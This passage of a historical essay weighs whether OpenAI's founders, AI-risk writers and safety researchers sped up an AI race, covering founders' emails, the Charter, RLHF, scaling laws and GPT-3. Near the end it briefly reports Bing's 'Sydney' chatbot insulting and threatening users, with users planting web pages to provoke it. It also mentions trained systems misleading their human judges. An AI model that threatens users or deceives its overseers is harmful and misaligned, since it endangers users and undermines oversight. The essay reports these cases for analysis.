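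Alexander did not object to the founding of a second laboratory, although people sometimes cite the essay as a warning against it. He wrote that people in the field had already told him that competition was heating up, with several careless teams moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation" by people trying to get ahead of them. The objection to a second laboratory appears in a later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which argues that DeepMind, however dangerous it might have been by itself, became more dangerous once it had a credible close competitor, and that OpenAI made further competitors easier to create by publishing its results.

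Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, was less hostile to sharing than Alexander and expected its short-term effects to be mostly good. Openness about safety measures and goals seemed helpful to him in the long run too, but he warned that publishing source code and scientific results could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrived. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that safety researchers were split over openness and said that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

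The founders learned of Alexander's argument almost immediately. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever replied within the hour and accepted most of Alexander's argument. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

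Three weeks after telling the public that everything would be free to use, the founders agreed in private that it would not be. They did not keep this entirely secret. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The plan to become less open later is a fair reply to Alexander, since Dr. Amoral could not download unpublished work. But it leaves the objection about a second laboratory unanswered, because a secretive competitor can frighten DeepMind as much as an open one. If openness was partly a way to attract researchers whom Google also wanted, it was one of the ways OpenAI competed.

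### The need for billions

In 2015 the founders could still believe that a small laboratory might compete on talent. Altman wanted to begin with seven to ten people, and as late as February 2016 Sutskever thought that large computer clusters mattered less than ideas. By 2017 he had changed his mind. In an update on 12 June, he explained that researchers could now join hundreds of processors to run one very large experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times bigger. A month later he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought developers could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, and he listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among OpenAI's needs.

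OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 how much computing power it would need, from its progress on a program for the video game Dota. Its leaders then considered merging with the chip company Cerebras, selling a cryptocurrency, and attaching OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla. On 31 January 2018, Musk told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

The same day, Musk asked for the opinion of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy doubted that OpenAI could raise enough money to compete seriously. He wrote that if it kept publishing without that money, "you might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. This was close to the critics' argument, though Karpathy wanted OpenAI to succeed. He proposed funding it with money from Tesla's car and truck sales. Musk agreed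 and, when the others did not, left the board that February. In December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" and that, without a dramatic change, it had a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Altman told Musk that month that he was already discussing an investment of several billion dollars. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began later that year.

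These decisions are harder to defend than the founding was. The founders did not know in 2015 that matching Google would take billions, but they knew by mid-2017. They could then have given up building AGI and spent their money on safety research, or on pressing governments for the regulation that Altman had offered to support. Instead they looked for a way to bring in investors. Founding OpenAI may have created the rivalry, but turning to investors intensified it by bringing in more money and another of the world's richest companies.

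### The promise in the Charter

OpenAI's leaders wrote about the danger of a race while they were looking for this money. On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles that he planned to release the following week. The draft warned that the last stages of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

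This was an unusual promise for a laboratory, and in principle it addresses the right problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity between teams leads them to cut corners, and a believable promise to help the winner would reduce that enmity. Brockman seems to have meant the promise, at least in January 2018, when he told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not risk the world in a close race.

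But the promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values. The obvious candidate in 2018 was DeepMind, and seven months earlier OpenAI's chief scientist and its future president had written that DeepMind's head might create a dictatorship. It's hard to imagine them handing him their researchers and computers. The promise also applied only near the end of the race. Until then, the draft said, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocating policy and safety would not be enough. A company that follows both principles keeps up with the leader for years, which gives everyone else a reason to hurry, and stops only near the end.

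The Charter matters to the question of blame mainly because it shows that OpenAI's leaders had foreseen the danger of a race by April 2018 at the latest. They accepted that risk in order to have influence over AGI, so it was a side effect rather than an aim. Their defence therefore depends on whether the influence justified the risk.

### Yudkowsky's charge and the replies to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that everything else its founders had done in their lives was a rounding error by comparison. He said the launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI. According to the quotation site Quotewise, he also said the founders had misunderstood the problem by worrying that a secret elite would get AI, when the trouble was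 that "nobody knows how to build the thing", by which he presumably meant building it safely.

Cooperation between laboratories depends on each believing that the other will hold back too. That is difficult when one exists because its founders distrusted the other, and the emails suggest that the distrust lasted. In January 2018, Brockman described the Partnership on AI, a body companies had set up to discuss the responsible use of AI, as something Hassabis had originally created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

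The obvious reply is that there was little cooperation to destroy. Google had outbid three rivals for Hinton's team in December 2012, and the safety council it promised DeepMind met once. Alexander was hearing about a heated competition within days of OpenAI's launch, too soon for OpenAI to have caused it. Researchers' pay also suggests that companies were not holding back. Brockman's notes from February 2016 mention one researcher with a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year, and another at Google receiving $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares.

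This reply is strong against the claim that OpenAI ended a working arrangement, and Yudkowsky partly concedes the point by using the word "nascent". It is weaker against the claim that OpenAI removed an opportunity. While DeepMind was the only large laboratory aiming at AGI, its leaders could have slowed down as they neared it without worrying that someone with the same goal was close behind.

OpenAI's defenders also point out that safety-minded researchers helped to plan it. Months before the launch, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting an AI research organisation, so some critics are wrong to say that Musk acted before talking to anyone. Besides Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, the guests included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, all three of whom cared about the dangers of AI. Their presence is good evidence that the founders took safety seriously.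 It was less useful as a check on the plan, because all three went on to work at OpenAI and the reported guest list includes nobody from Yudkowsky's institute, whose staff would have been more likely to object.

The strongest defence of founding OpenAI is that leaving AGI to Google was also dangerous. DeepMind's own founders spent three years trying to gain independence from Google, so Altman and Musk were not alone in doubting that it should have sole control of AGI. But if the first company to reach AGI gains power over everyone else, adding a competitor changes who might hold that power, and perhaps how carefully they build the AI, without spreading the power more widely. If being first matters much less than that, a Google monopoly would have been closer to an ordinary business monopoly, which governments know how to break up. The case for OpenAI therefore holds only if the advantage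 of being first falls between these two cases, or if OpenAI's founders would have used the power better than Page or Hassabis, which two of them were no longer sure of by September 2017.

How much harm the launch itself did depends on how close OpenAI came to the leader. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a newcomer far behind the leader doesn't change anyone's safety level, and OpenAI's founders believed it was far behind for its first three years. If Musk's estimate of 0% had been right, Yudkowsky's charge would be badly exaggerated. The estimate was wrong because OpenAI went on to raise money from investors and develop language models.

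If these four had not founded OpenAI, DeepMind would probably still have faced a rival before long. Musk had failed to buy DeepMind in 2014, wanted to build AGI at Tesla when he left OpenAI in 2018, and started his own company, xAI, in 2023, so he at least would probably have competed with Google. But he would have needed researchers, and the best could already earn far more elsewhere. OpenAI recruited them in 2015 partly by presenting itself as the safe and public-spirited alternative. Brockman called this its "moral high ground" and its biggest tool. Musk would have found it much harder to make that case for a laboratory inside a car company, which might have taken years longer to become a serious competitor.

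## Whether people who warned about AI sped it up

Yudkowsky blames OpenAI's founders for the race, and some people blame him. They say that warning people that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone also advertised the machine. Anyone who took the warning seriously had to believe that someone could build such a machine, perhaps soon, and that it would be the most powerful invention in history. Some listeners who believed this concluded that they should build it first.

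### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky first tried to speed AI up, founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible. At the time, he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also work out what was right. On a mailing list in December 1998, he had argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had answered that a machine could be highly intelligent and have no motive to behave morally.

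Within a few years Yudkowsky had accepted the point, and his institute turned to making AI safe. But for a long time the institute still hoped to work out how to build a friendly superintelligence itself. He began campaigning publicly against building advanced AI at all only in 2023, according to TIME (2023). The year before, he had announced that he put humanity's chances of survival at 0%.

The people who met Yudkowsky around 2010 heard that AGI was coming and that somebody careful had to build it, which gave them a fairly good reason to start a company. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman told the reporters that the goal was to reduce the technology's downsides, not to pause its development.

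### The introduction to Peter Thiel

Legg, who already knew Yudkowsky, took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky then introduced them to Thiel, an early funder of the institute. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind.

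Yudkowsky did not give the founders their aim. millicosm says that Hassabis had decided to build AGI by the end of his doctorate, and that Legg believed in it long before the two met. Legg may have taken some of his ideas from Yudkowsky, but he also knew Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who promoted superintelligence to a far larger audience, with much more enthusiasm and much less fear.

The introduction probably made little difference either. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had been preparing to meet Thiel for a year and had planned to use chess to get his attention. Someone that determined would probably have found another way to reach Thiel at a conference full of his acquaintances.

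Thiel's money would have been harder to replace. It was DeepMind's first significant investment and one of Thiel's first outside Silicon Valley, according to Business Insider. Mallaby doubts that anyone else would have invested. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the most likely substitute, but he wrote in a reply to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round. His fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn had also become interested in AI through Yudkowsky's essays, so the most likely substitute came from the same small circle.

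This makes the institute and its conference a more important cause than the introduction. In 2010 they brought together people who wanted to build AGI and rich people who didn't find the idea ridiculous, and few other places had both. But Thiel had his own reasons for investing. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, he liked DeepMind partly because backing it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream to fund further. He later showed no sympathy for Yudkowsky's fears. Gizmodo reports that in a private lecture years later, he said a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

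Without Yudkowsky's institute, DeepMind might have started a year or two later, or Hassabis might have begun the work in a university. Big companies were bidding for AI researchers by the end of 2012, so the delay would probably not have been much longer.

### How *Superintelligence* affected Musk and Altman

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and took the argument to a much wider audience. It argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any goal, and that people might be unable to correct it once it became powerful. On 3 August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

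The book cannot have started Musk's interest in AI. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* noted at the time that he had already invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company trying to match human intelligence in vision, language and movement. He had also tried and failed to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues trace his alarm to his conversation about Mars with Hassabis in about 2012.

That conversation is the best example of a warning about AI that attracted investment in it. Musk soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He then boasted about the investment to Larry Page, which may have been an important reason Google bought the company, according to the LessWrong review. If so, the warning helped bring in Google as well as Musk. But the boast may not have mattered much, because Page also saw DeepMind's program playing Atari games, and Google was already buying AI companies.

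Musk's fear of AI also turned him against Page. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, the two argued about whether machines would replace humanity. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult the last straw. But Altman had proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI in May, and Musk had agreed to his detailed plan in June, so the quarrel can only have strengthened a decision that Musk had mostly made.

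Bostrom's book had a better chance of influencing Altman. In February 2015, three months before he wrote to Musk, Altman recommended it on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he was interested in AI before the book came out. In February 2014 he wrote that AI was probably the technology trend that people were wrongly ignoring. Bostrom's arguments may have led him to make safety "a first-class requirement" at OpenAI, but the reason he gave for proposing the laboratory was that someone other than Google should get there first.

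*Superintelligence* also contained a reason not to start a rival AI lab. It discusses the danger of races between AI developers, and Bostrom had co-authored a 2013 model in which rival teams cut back on safety to stay ahead. Musk and Altman took from the book the idea that AGI would be enormously powerful and dangerous, and then set up OpenAI, a competitor to Google DeepMind.

The warnings probably helped OpenAI most with recruitment. Musk and Altman might well have wanted a laboratory anyway, but OpenAI's offer of a safer alternative to Google would have meant little to researchers who had never heard that AGI might be dangerous.

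### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone would discuss the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

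The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the post, read it as Altman retaliating against a critic. The remark about the prize supports that reading, since Altman must have known Yudkowsky would hate the compliment. The post was also convenient for Altman, because criticism of OpenAI sounds weaker if the critic helped create the company. Still, the two men were on good enough terms to pose for a selfie with the musician Grimes that same month.

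Altman's claims may be true even if he made them to provoke, and each should be assessed separately. He is well placed to know what interested him and his friends in AGI. He also took part in the decision to found OpenAI, so his account of it carries some weight, though he was writing more than seven years later and had emphasized Google in his 2015 proposals. He has no first-hand knowledge of DeepMind's funding in 2010, but other accounts confirm that Yudkowsky helped.

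The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much less believable. In 2012 Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million after one of its researchers saw how accurately their neural network recognised objects. Baidu, Google and Microsoft then bid in an auction for a technique that worked, and there is no sign that any of them did so because of Yudkowsky. Altman, who made the claim about Yudkowsky, has a stronger claim himself, because he raised billions of dollars for OpenAI and released ChatGPT.

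### Staying friendly with the laboratories

People who feared AI also helped AI companies by working with them. In August 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that AI safety worked as environmentalism would if oil companies and activists belonged to a single "fossil fuel community", where they went to the same parties and an activist bored of protesting might become a coal baron. Safety advocates had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the largest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

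Alexander nevertheless thought the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim". A campaign to shame them would do most harm to the companies that could be shamed and hand the lead to others that cared less. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, dates he admitted he had made up. The companies also paid for useful safety research and gave researchers access to their latest models. If the movement became hostile, it might lose both and alienate the AI researchers it hoped to recruit, much as environmentalists had alienated Texas oilmen. Friendly companies might also agree to temporary measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or slow down as they neared superintelligence.

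This argument depends heavily on the invented dates. Four extra years might not be worth letting a less careful company win, but Alexander conceded that the choice could be between 2030 and 2060, and thirty years of safety research could matter far more than which company wins. He also acknowledged that regulation had effectively stopped other industries, citing genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States.

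His argument also needs the careful companies to have a lead they can use to work on safety. Yet he wrote in the same essay that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race against DeepMind. Supporting several careful companies at once takes away the lead any one of them could have had. Nobody outside the companies could make them slow down near the end, so that was only a hope.

Alexander may also have overestimated the risks of confrontation. Yudkowsky told TIME that when he began calling for a halt in 2023, he expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" and was surprised that people listened. A reporter brought up his call at a White House press briefing. But this shows only that the public would listen, not whether AI researchers would have turned against safety work, as Alexander feared. A campaign in 2015 might also have found a much smaller audience than one that began just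 after ChatGPT.

### The comparison with Leo Szilard

In 2026 Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss worries about AI in a 2015 Vox article, which he wrote after attending a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The blogger henryaj replied in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the people who had been right might have done more harm. Many of them went to work at the companies building the AI they feared, and some contributed to RLHF and the scaling laws that made large language models useful and worth paying for. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened without them.

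henryaj compares people worried about AI with the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1933 realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard saw that it could lead to a bomb, tried to keep the idea secret and later urged other physicists not to publish. When he came to believe that Germany was working on a bomb, he pressed the US government to build one first. henryaj suggests that people worried about AI should have tried secrecy before trying to build it first.

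Secrecy worked less well in nuclear physics than this suggests. In 1939 a French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie published its results on nuclear fission despite being asked to withhold them. American physicists later did stop publishing, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their silence, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

Secrecy would have been harder still for AI, because the idea of superintelligence was never secret. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and by 2000 millions of people had seen films about AI turning on humanity. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could not have hidden the idea by staying silent. The comparison works better for technical results, which a laboratory can keep secret for at least a while.

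Szilard's second plan is the closer parallel. He and OpenAI's founders both took the danger of a technology as a reason to build it before someone worse did. The rival Szilard feared was much weaker than he thought, because Germany never came near to building a bomb. OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis as a rival, but their released messages give little evidence that he wanted to be a dictator.

### Blame for a true warning

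Suppose a geologist finds that the hill above a village is full of gold, and that digging there will make the hill collapse onto the houses. She can hardly explain the danger without mentioning the gold. If some of the villagers dig anyway, most of the blame is theirs, because she told them what would happen. She deserves some of it if she had good reason to expect them to dig and could have protected the village more quietly, and more if she also introduced one of them to someone who could fund the digging.

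Bostrom bears almost no blame for any speedup in AI. AI's potential was already common knowledge, and his book *Superintelligence* focused on the danger and gave readers no help in building anything.

Yudkowsky's case is harder to excuse. After hearing of superintelligence, he had tried to build it himself as fast as he could, so he knew better than most people how the idea could affect an ambitious listener. He also helped DeepMind find money. In his defence, its founders took the danger seriously, and in 2010 it seemed reasonable to want a careful laboratory with no rivals. He probably misjudged how long DeepMind would stay careful or without rivals, but he neither ran the company nor sold it to Google.

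Hassabis deserves more blame than either of them for warnings that attracted support for building AI. When he told Musk that AI could follow people to Mars, he was running a company that was building AI and needed rich supporters. Musk and Altman later used the danger of AGI similarly, to recruit researchers to a laboratory that would build it.

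## Safety researchers' work on GPT and human feedback, 2017–2020

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the guests at the Menlo Park dinner, were both working on AI safety at OpenAI by 2017. Over the next three years, they and their colleagues found a practical way to train AI systems on people's judgements, measured how language models improve with size, and built GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any earlier one of its kind. OpenAI later used all of this work to build ChatGPT. Critics say that people who joined OpenAI to make AI safe did much of the work behind AI's commercial success.

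### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's Atari program, needs a score to learn from. Atari games provide one, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a prediction of what people would prefer as the score.

To train a chatbot this way, a developer first has people pick the better of two answers to the same question, many thousands of times. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score highly. People also compare some of the new answers, so that the reward model stays accurate as the chatbot changes.

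The reward model learns by predicting choices. If it gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

A score of 2 for A and 1 for B predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 points raises this to 95%. If people pick B more often than predicted, training narrows the gap or reverses it. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings corresponding to a chance of winning.

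In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested learning from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one they preferred, judging less than 1% of what the programs did. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no scoring formula.

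The Atari results were weaker. After 5,500 comparisons, the program still could not finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

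Researchers had already trained programs on human ratings, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, but only on much simpler tasks. Their 2017 work made the method cheap enough for modern systems. They estimated that training a program to play an Atari game took about $36 of human labour and $25 of computing. They presented the work as a step towards giving AI systems the goals people actually want, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the danger of failing to do so. They also wrote that the method could extend machine learning to more tasks, so they knew it might be useful for ordinary products.

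Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were evidently cooperating in the same year that OpenAI's leaders worried about a dictatorship under Hassabis.

### From backflips to language models

Christiano wanted to use RLHF on language from the start. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, built a prototype in mid-2017 that did not look good enough to develop further. In 2018 Radford produced the first GPT, a network that learned to predict the next word in a text.

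According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei wanted a model that people could talk to about human values, but the first GPT was too limited. He and Radford began working together, and Amodei's safety researchers trained larger and larger versions. This led to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Amodei later said the whole reason for scaling up the models was that they were not smart enough for RLHF. Olah, by then a colleague of his, added that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends so that others would take its concerns seriously.

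OpenAI warned that people might misuse GPT-2 and held back the full release for about nine months. But GPT-2 persuaded many doubters within OpenAI that language models were worth pursuing. According to Hao, Amodei came to see scaling them as perhaps the fastest path to AGI.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how performance had risen with size. They trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. When a model had enough data and training time, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N in a simple way:

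L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a 5% reduction. By the same formula, going from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, would cut the loss by about 30%. With ten times as much computing power, a developer should make the model about five times bigger and train it on twice as much data.

Scaling laws made a very large training run easier to justify to its funders. A laboratory could train some small models cheaply, fit a line to the results, and estimate how well a model a hundred times larger would predict text. The same laws implied that progress would be expensive, because each further 5% reduction in prediction error required doubling the model's size.

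Kaplan and colleagues did not know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and they expected their formulas to fail at or before a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such scaling laws as local fits to data rather than universal theorems. Investors who trusted them were therefore betting that the formulas would keep holding and that better text prediction would turn into something people would buy.

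*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the advice to favour bigger models to the development of GPT-3. The paper that gave this advice was published six months after Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI, so its publication cannot have led to OpenAI's first large investment. OpenAI's staff may have used early versions of the results in their own planning. Publication mattered more for other companies, which could now see how to spend a large computing budget and roughly what they would get for it. The paper's closing discussion suggested ways to train even larger models but did not address the risks.

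### How GPT-3 got ten thousand chips

Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. Hao reports that neither OpenAI's video-game program nor its robotic hand impressed him, and that he wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which did well enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested that July and built OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics processors, according to a New Yorker article quoted by ArtsJournal.

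Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips at once to train a single language model. At the time, a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that the plan would work, and some argued for growing the models gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and the other leaders backed him. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible.

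Hao had good sources for this. The Nation (2025) notes that she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives and used internal memos and messages, though the company gave her little direct access. Some of the interviewees had by then taken sides in the quarrel that led Amodei's group to leave, so their memories of who pushed hardest may not be neutral.

Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the model immediately. He reasoned that if dangerous language models were coming anyway, a lead would give careful people time to make them safe. This argument resembles Altman's original case for OpenAI, and it depended on OpenAI keeping quiet about what it had built. Instead, Amodei's team published a paper describing GPT-3, and in June 2020 OpenAI announced that it would sell access to the model. Hao reports that Amodei and others felt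 Altman had manoeuvred them into the sale. That reduces Amodei's blame for the sale, but not for the paper his team wrote.

GPT-3 also gave Amodei a reason to continue. In a16z's *Improving AI*, he recalled being surprised that it could write simple Python programs and concluding that larger models would become very good at reasoning. The group later left to found Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the company's founders named GPT-3, the scaling laws and several safety projects among the work their team was known for.

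### Ellen's charge against the safety researchers

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, says that Amodei's circle were in effect "moderate accelerationists" who repeatedly chose work that sped up AI and gave weak safety reasons for it. The papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 drew competitors' attention to the benefits of size, and RLHF made the models polite enough to sell. In his view, researchers who wanted more time for safety had no good reason to publish either paper. He contrasts them with Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on whether language models had become too big.

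Ellen says that his post is not a balanced analysis and that he wanted to make a case against the company that was missing. He also concedes that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of the models and that Radford and others were not part of the safety community. His account of the GPT-3 decision comes mostly from Hao's book, so it doesn't independently confirm hers.

The researchers' main defence was that someone else would soon have built such models. Hao disputes this. In her account, Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, responded to GPT-3 by urging his colleagues to pool their computers for one giant model, but Google's leaders declined until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else put unlimited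 money into scaling before ChatGPT.

This is good evidence that OpenAI moved first and that its rivals' executives were slow, but weaker evidence that they would have stayed slow. By February 2020, Microsoft had trained a language model with 17 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. PaLM doesn't show what Google would have done if GPT-3 had never existed, but Google was already building on this scale by then, even if it was not yet spending as freely as it did later.

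Hao also reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led part of OpenAI's safety work, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for large language models, and that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. This case supports Ellen better than a general complaint about publishing does, because it involves a specific person, a rival company and a decision that followed.

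If Amodei had refused to work on GPT-3, OpenAI would probably still have scaled its models, since Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all wanted to. But he made the jump larger and faster by pressing for it while colleagues were proposing smaller steps. He deserves more blame for that than for the existence of large language models.

### Whether RLHF made the models easier to sell

Christiano defended his part in this work in January 2023. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because a company could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers. He argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would develop it. He thought safety researchers' accidental contribution to progress was probably small, because they were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He added that avoiding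 RLHF might only postpone progress and make it more abrupt later.

He also argued that harder safety work needs RLHF. In one proposal, called debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check alone. Like RLHF, debate needs a system that learns from expensive human judgements. Researchers also learn more from watching a trained system mislead its judges than from predicting that it might.

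Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers, and RLHF gave companies finer control over what a model would say. He believed it had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and said he had been arguing this for two years. He asked why, if the method was sure to appear anyway, no laboratory focused on capabilities had built it between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded.

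Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved much since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy for anyone to use. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up sales.

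Comparing two OpenAI models gives a partial test of what reinforcement learning added. According to commenters citing OpenAI's documentation, the company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised tuning, in which the model imitates answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter who used the models most days found that the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another found ChatGPT much better at conversation than text-davinci-002.

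These reports support Christiano's side on the narrow question of reinforcement learning, but they are users' impressions, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. And text-davinci-002 learned from human ratings too, so the comparison does not show what OpenAI could have sold without any human feedback.

Habryka thought a better test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, where users planted pages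 to provoke it.

The Bing case can't settle the matter, because it rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods and has too many other explanations. But it does show that average quality is a poor measure of whether a model is fit to sell, since a chatbot that usually gives excellent answers can still cause a scandal by threatening one journalist. Another commenter suggested that RLHF helps only modestly with producing good answers and more with avoiding bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about the models' abilities and Habryka about the obstacle to selling them.

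### If someone else would have done it

A commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference to safety, and if not, it did harm by making AI more capable. The first possibility is a serious problem for anyone who defends safety work by saying others would have done it anyway, because the benefits, like the harms, would then have happened without it.

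Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making something happen earlier. If RLHF did speed up AI, the harm still has to be weighed against the good. Both points are right, but the timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit. To show that the work was worthwhile, he has to show that safety research gained more from the head start than sales did.

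Suppose a charity builds a road into an empty valley so that it can open a clinic there. A developer would have built the same road five years later, when he was ready to put up houses. The charity gains time before the houses go up only if the developer still waits five years, rather than starting at once because the road is there. And if the clinic can't open until the valley has electricity, the early road may have helped only the developer.

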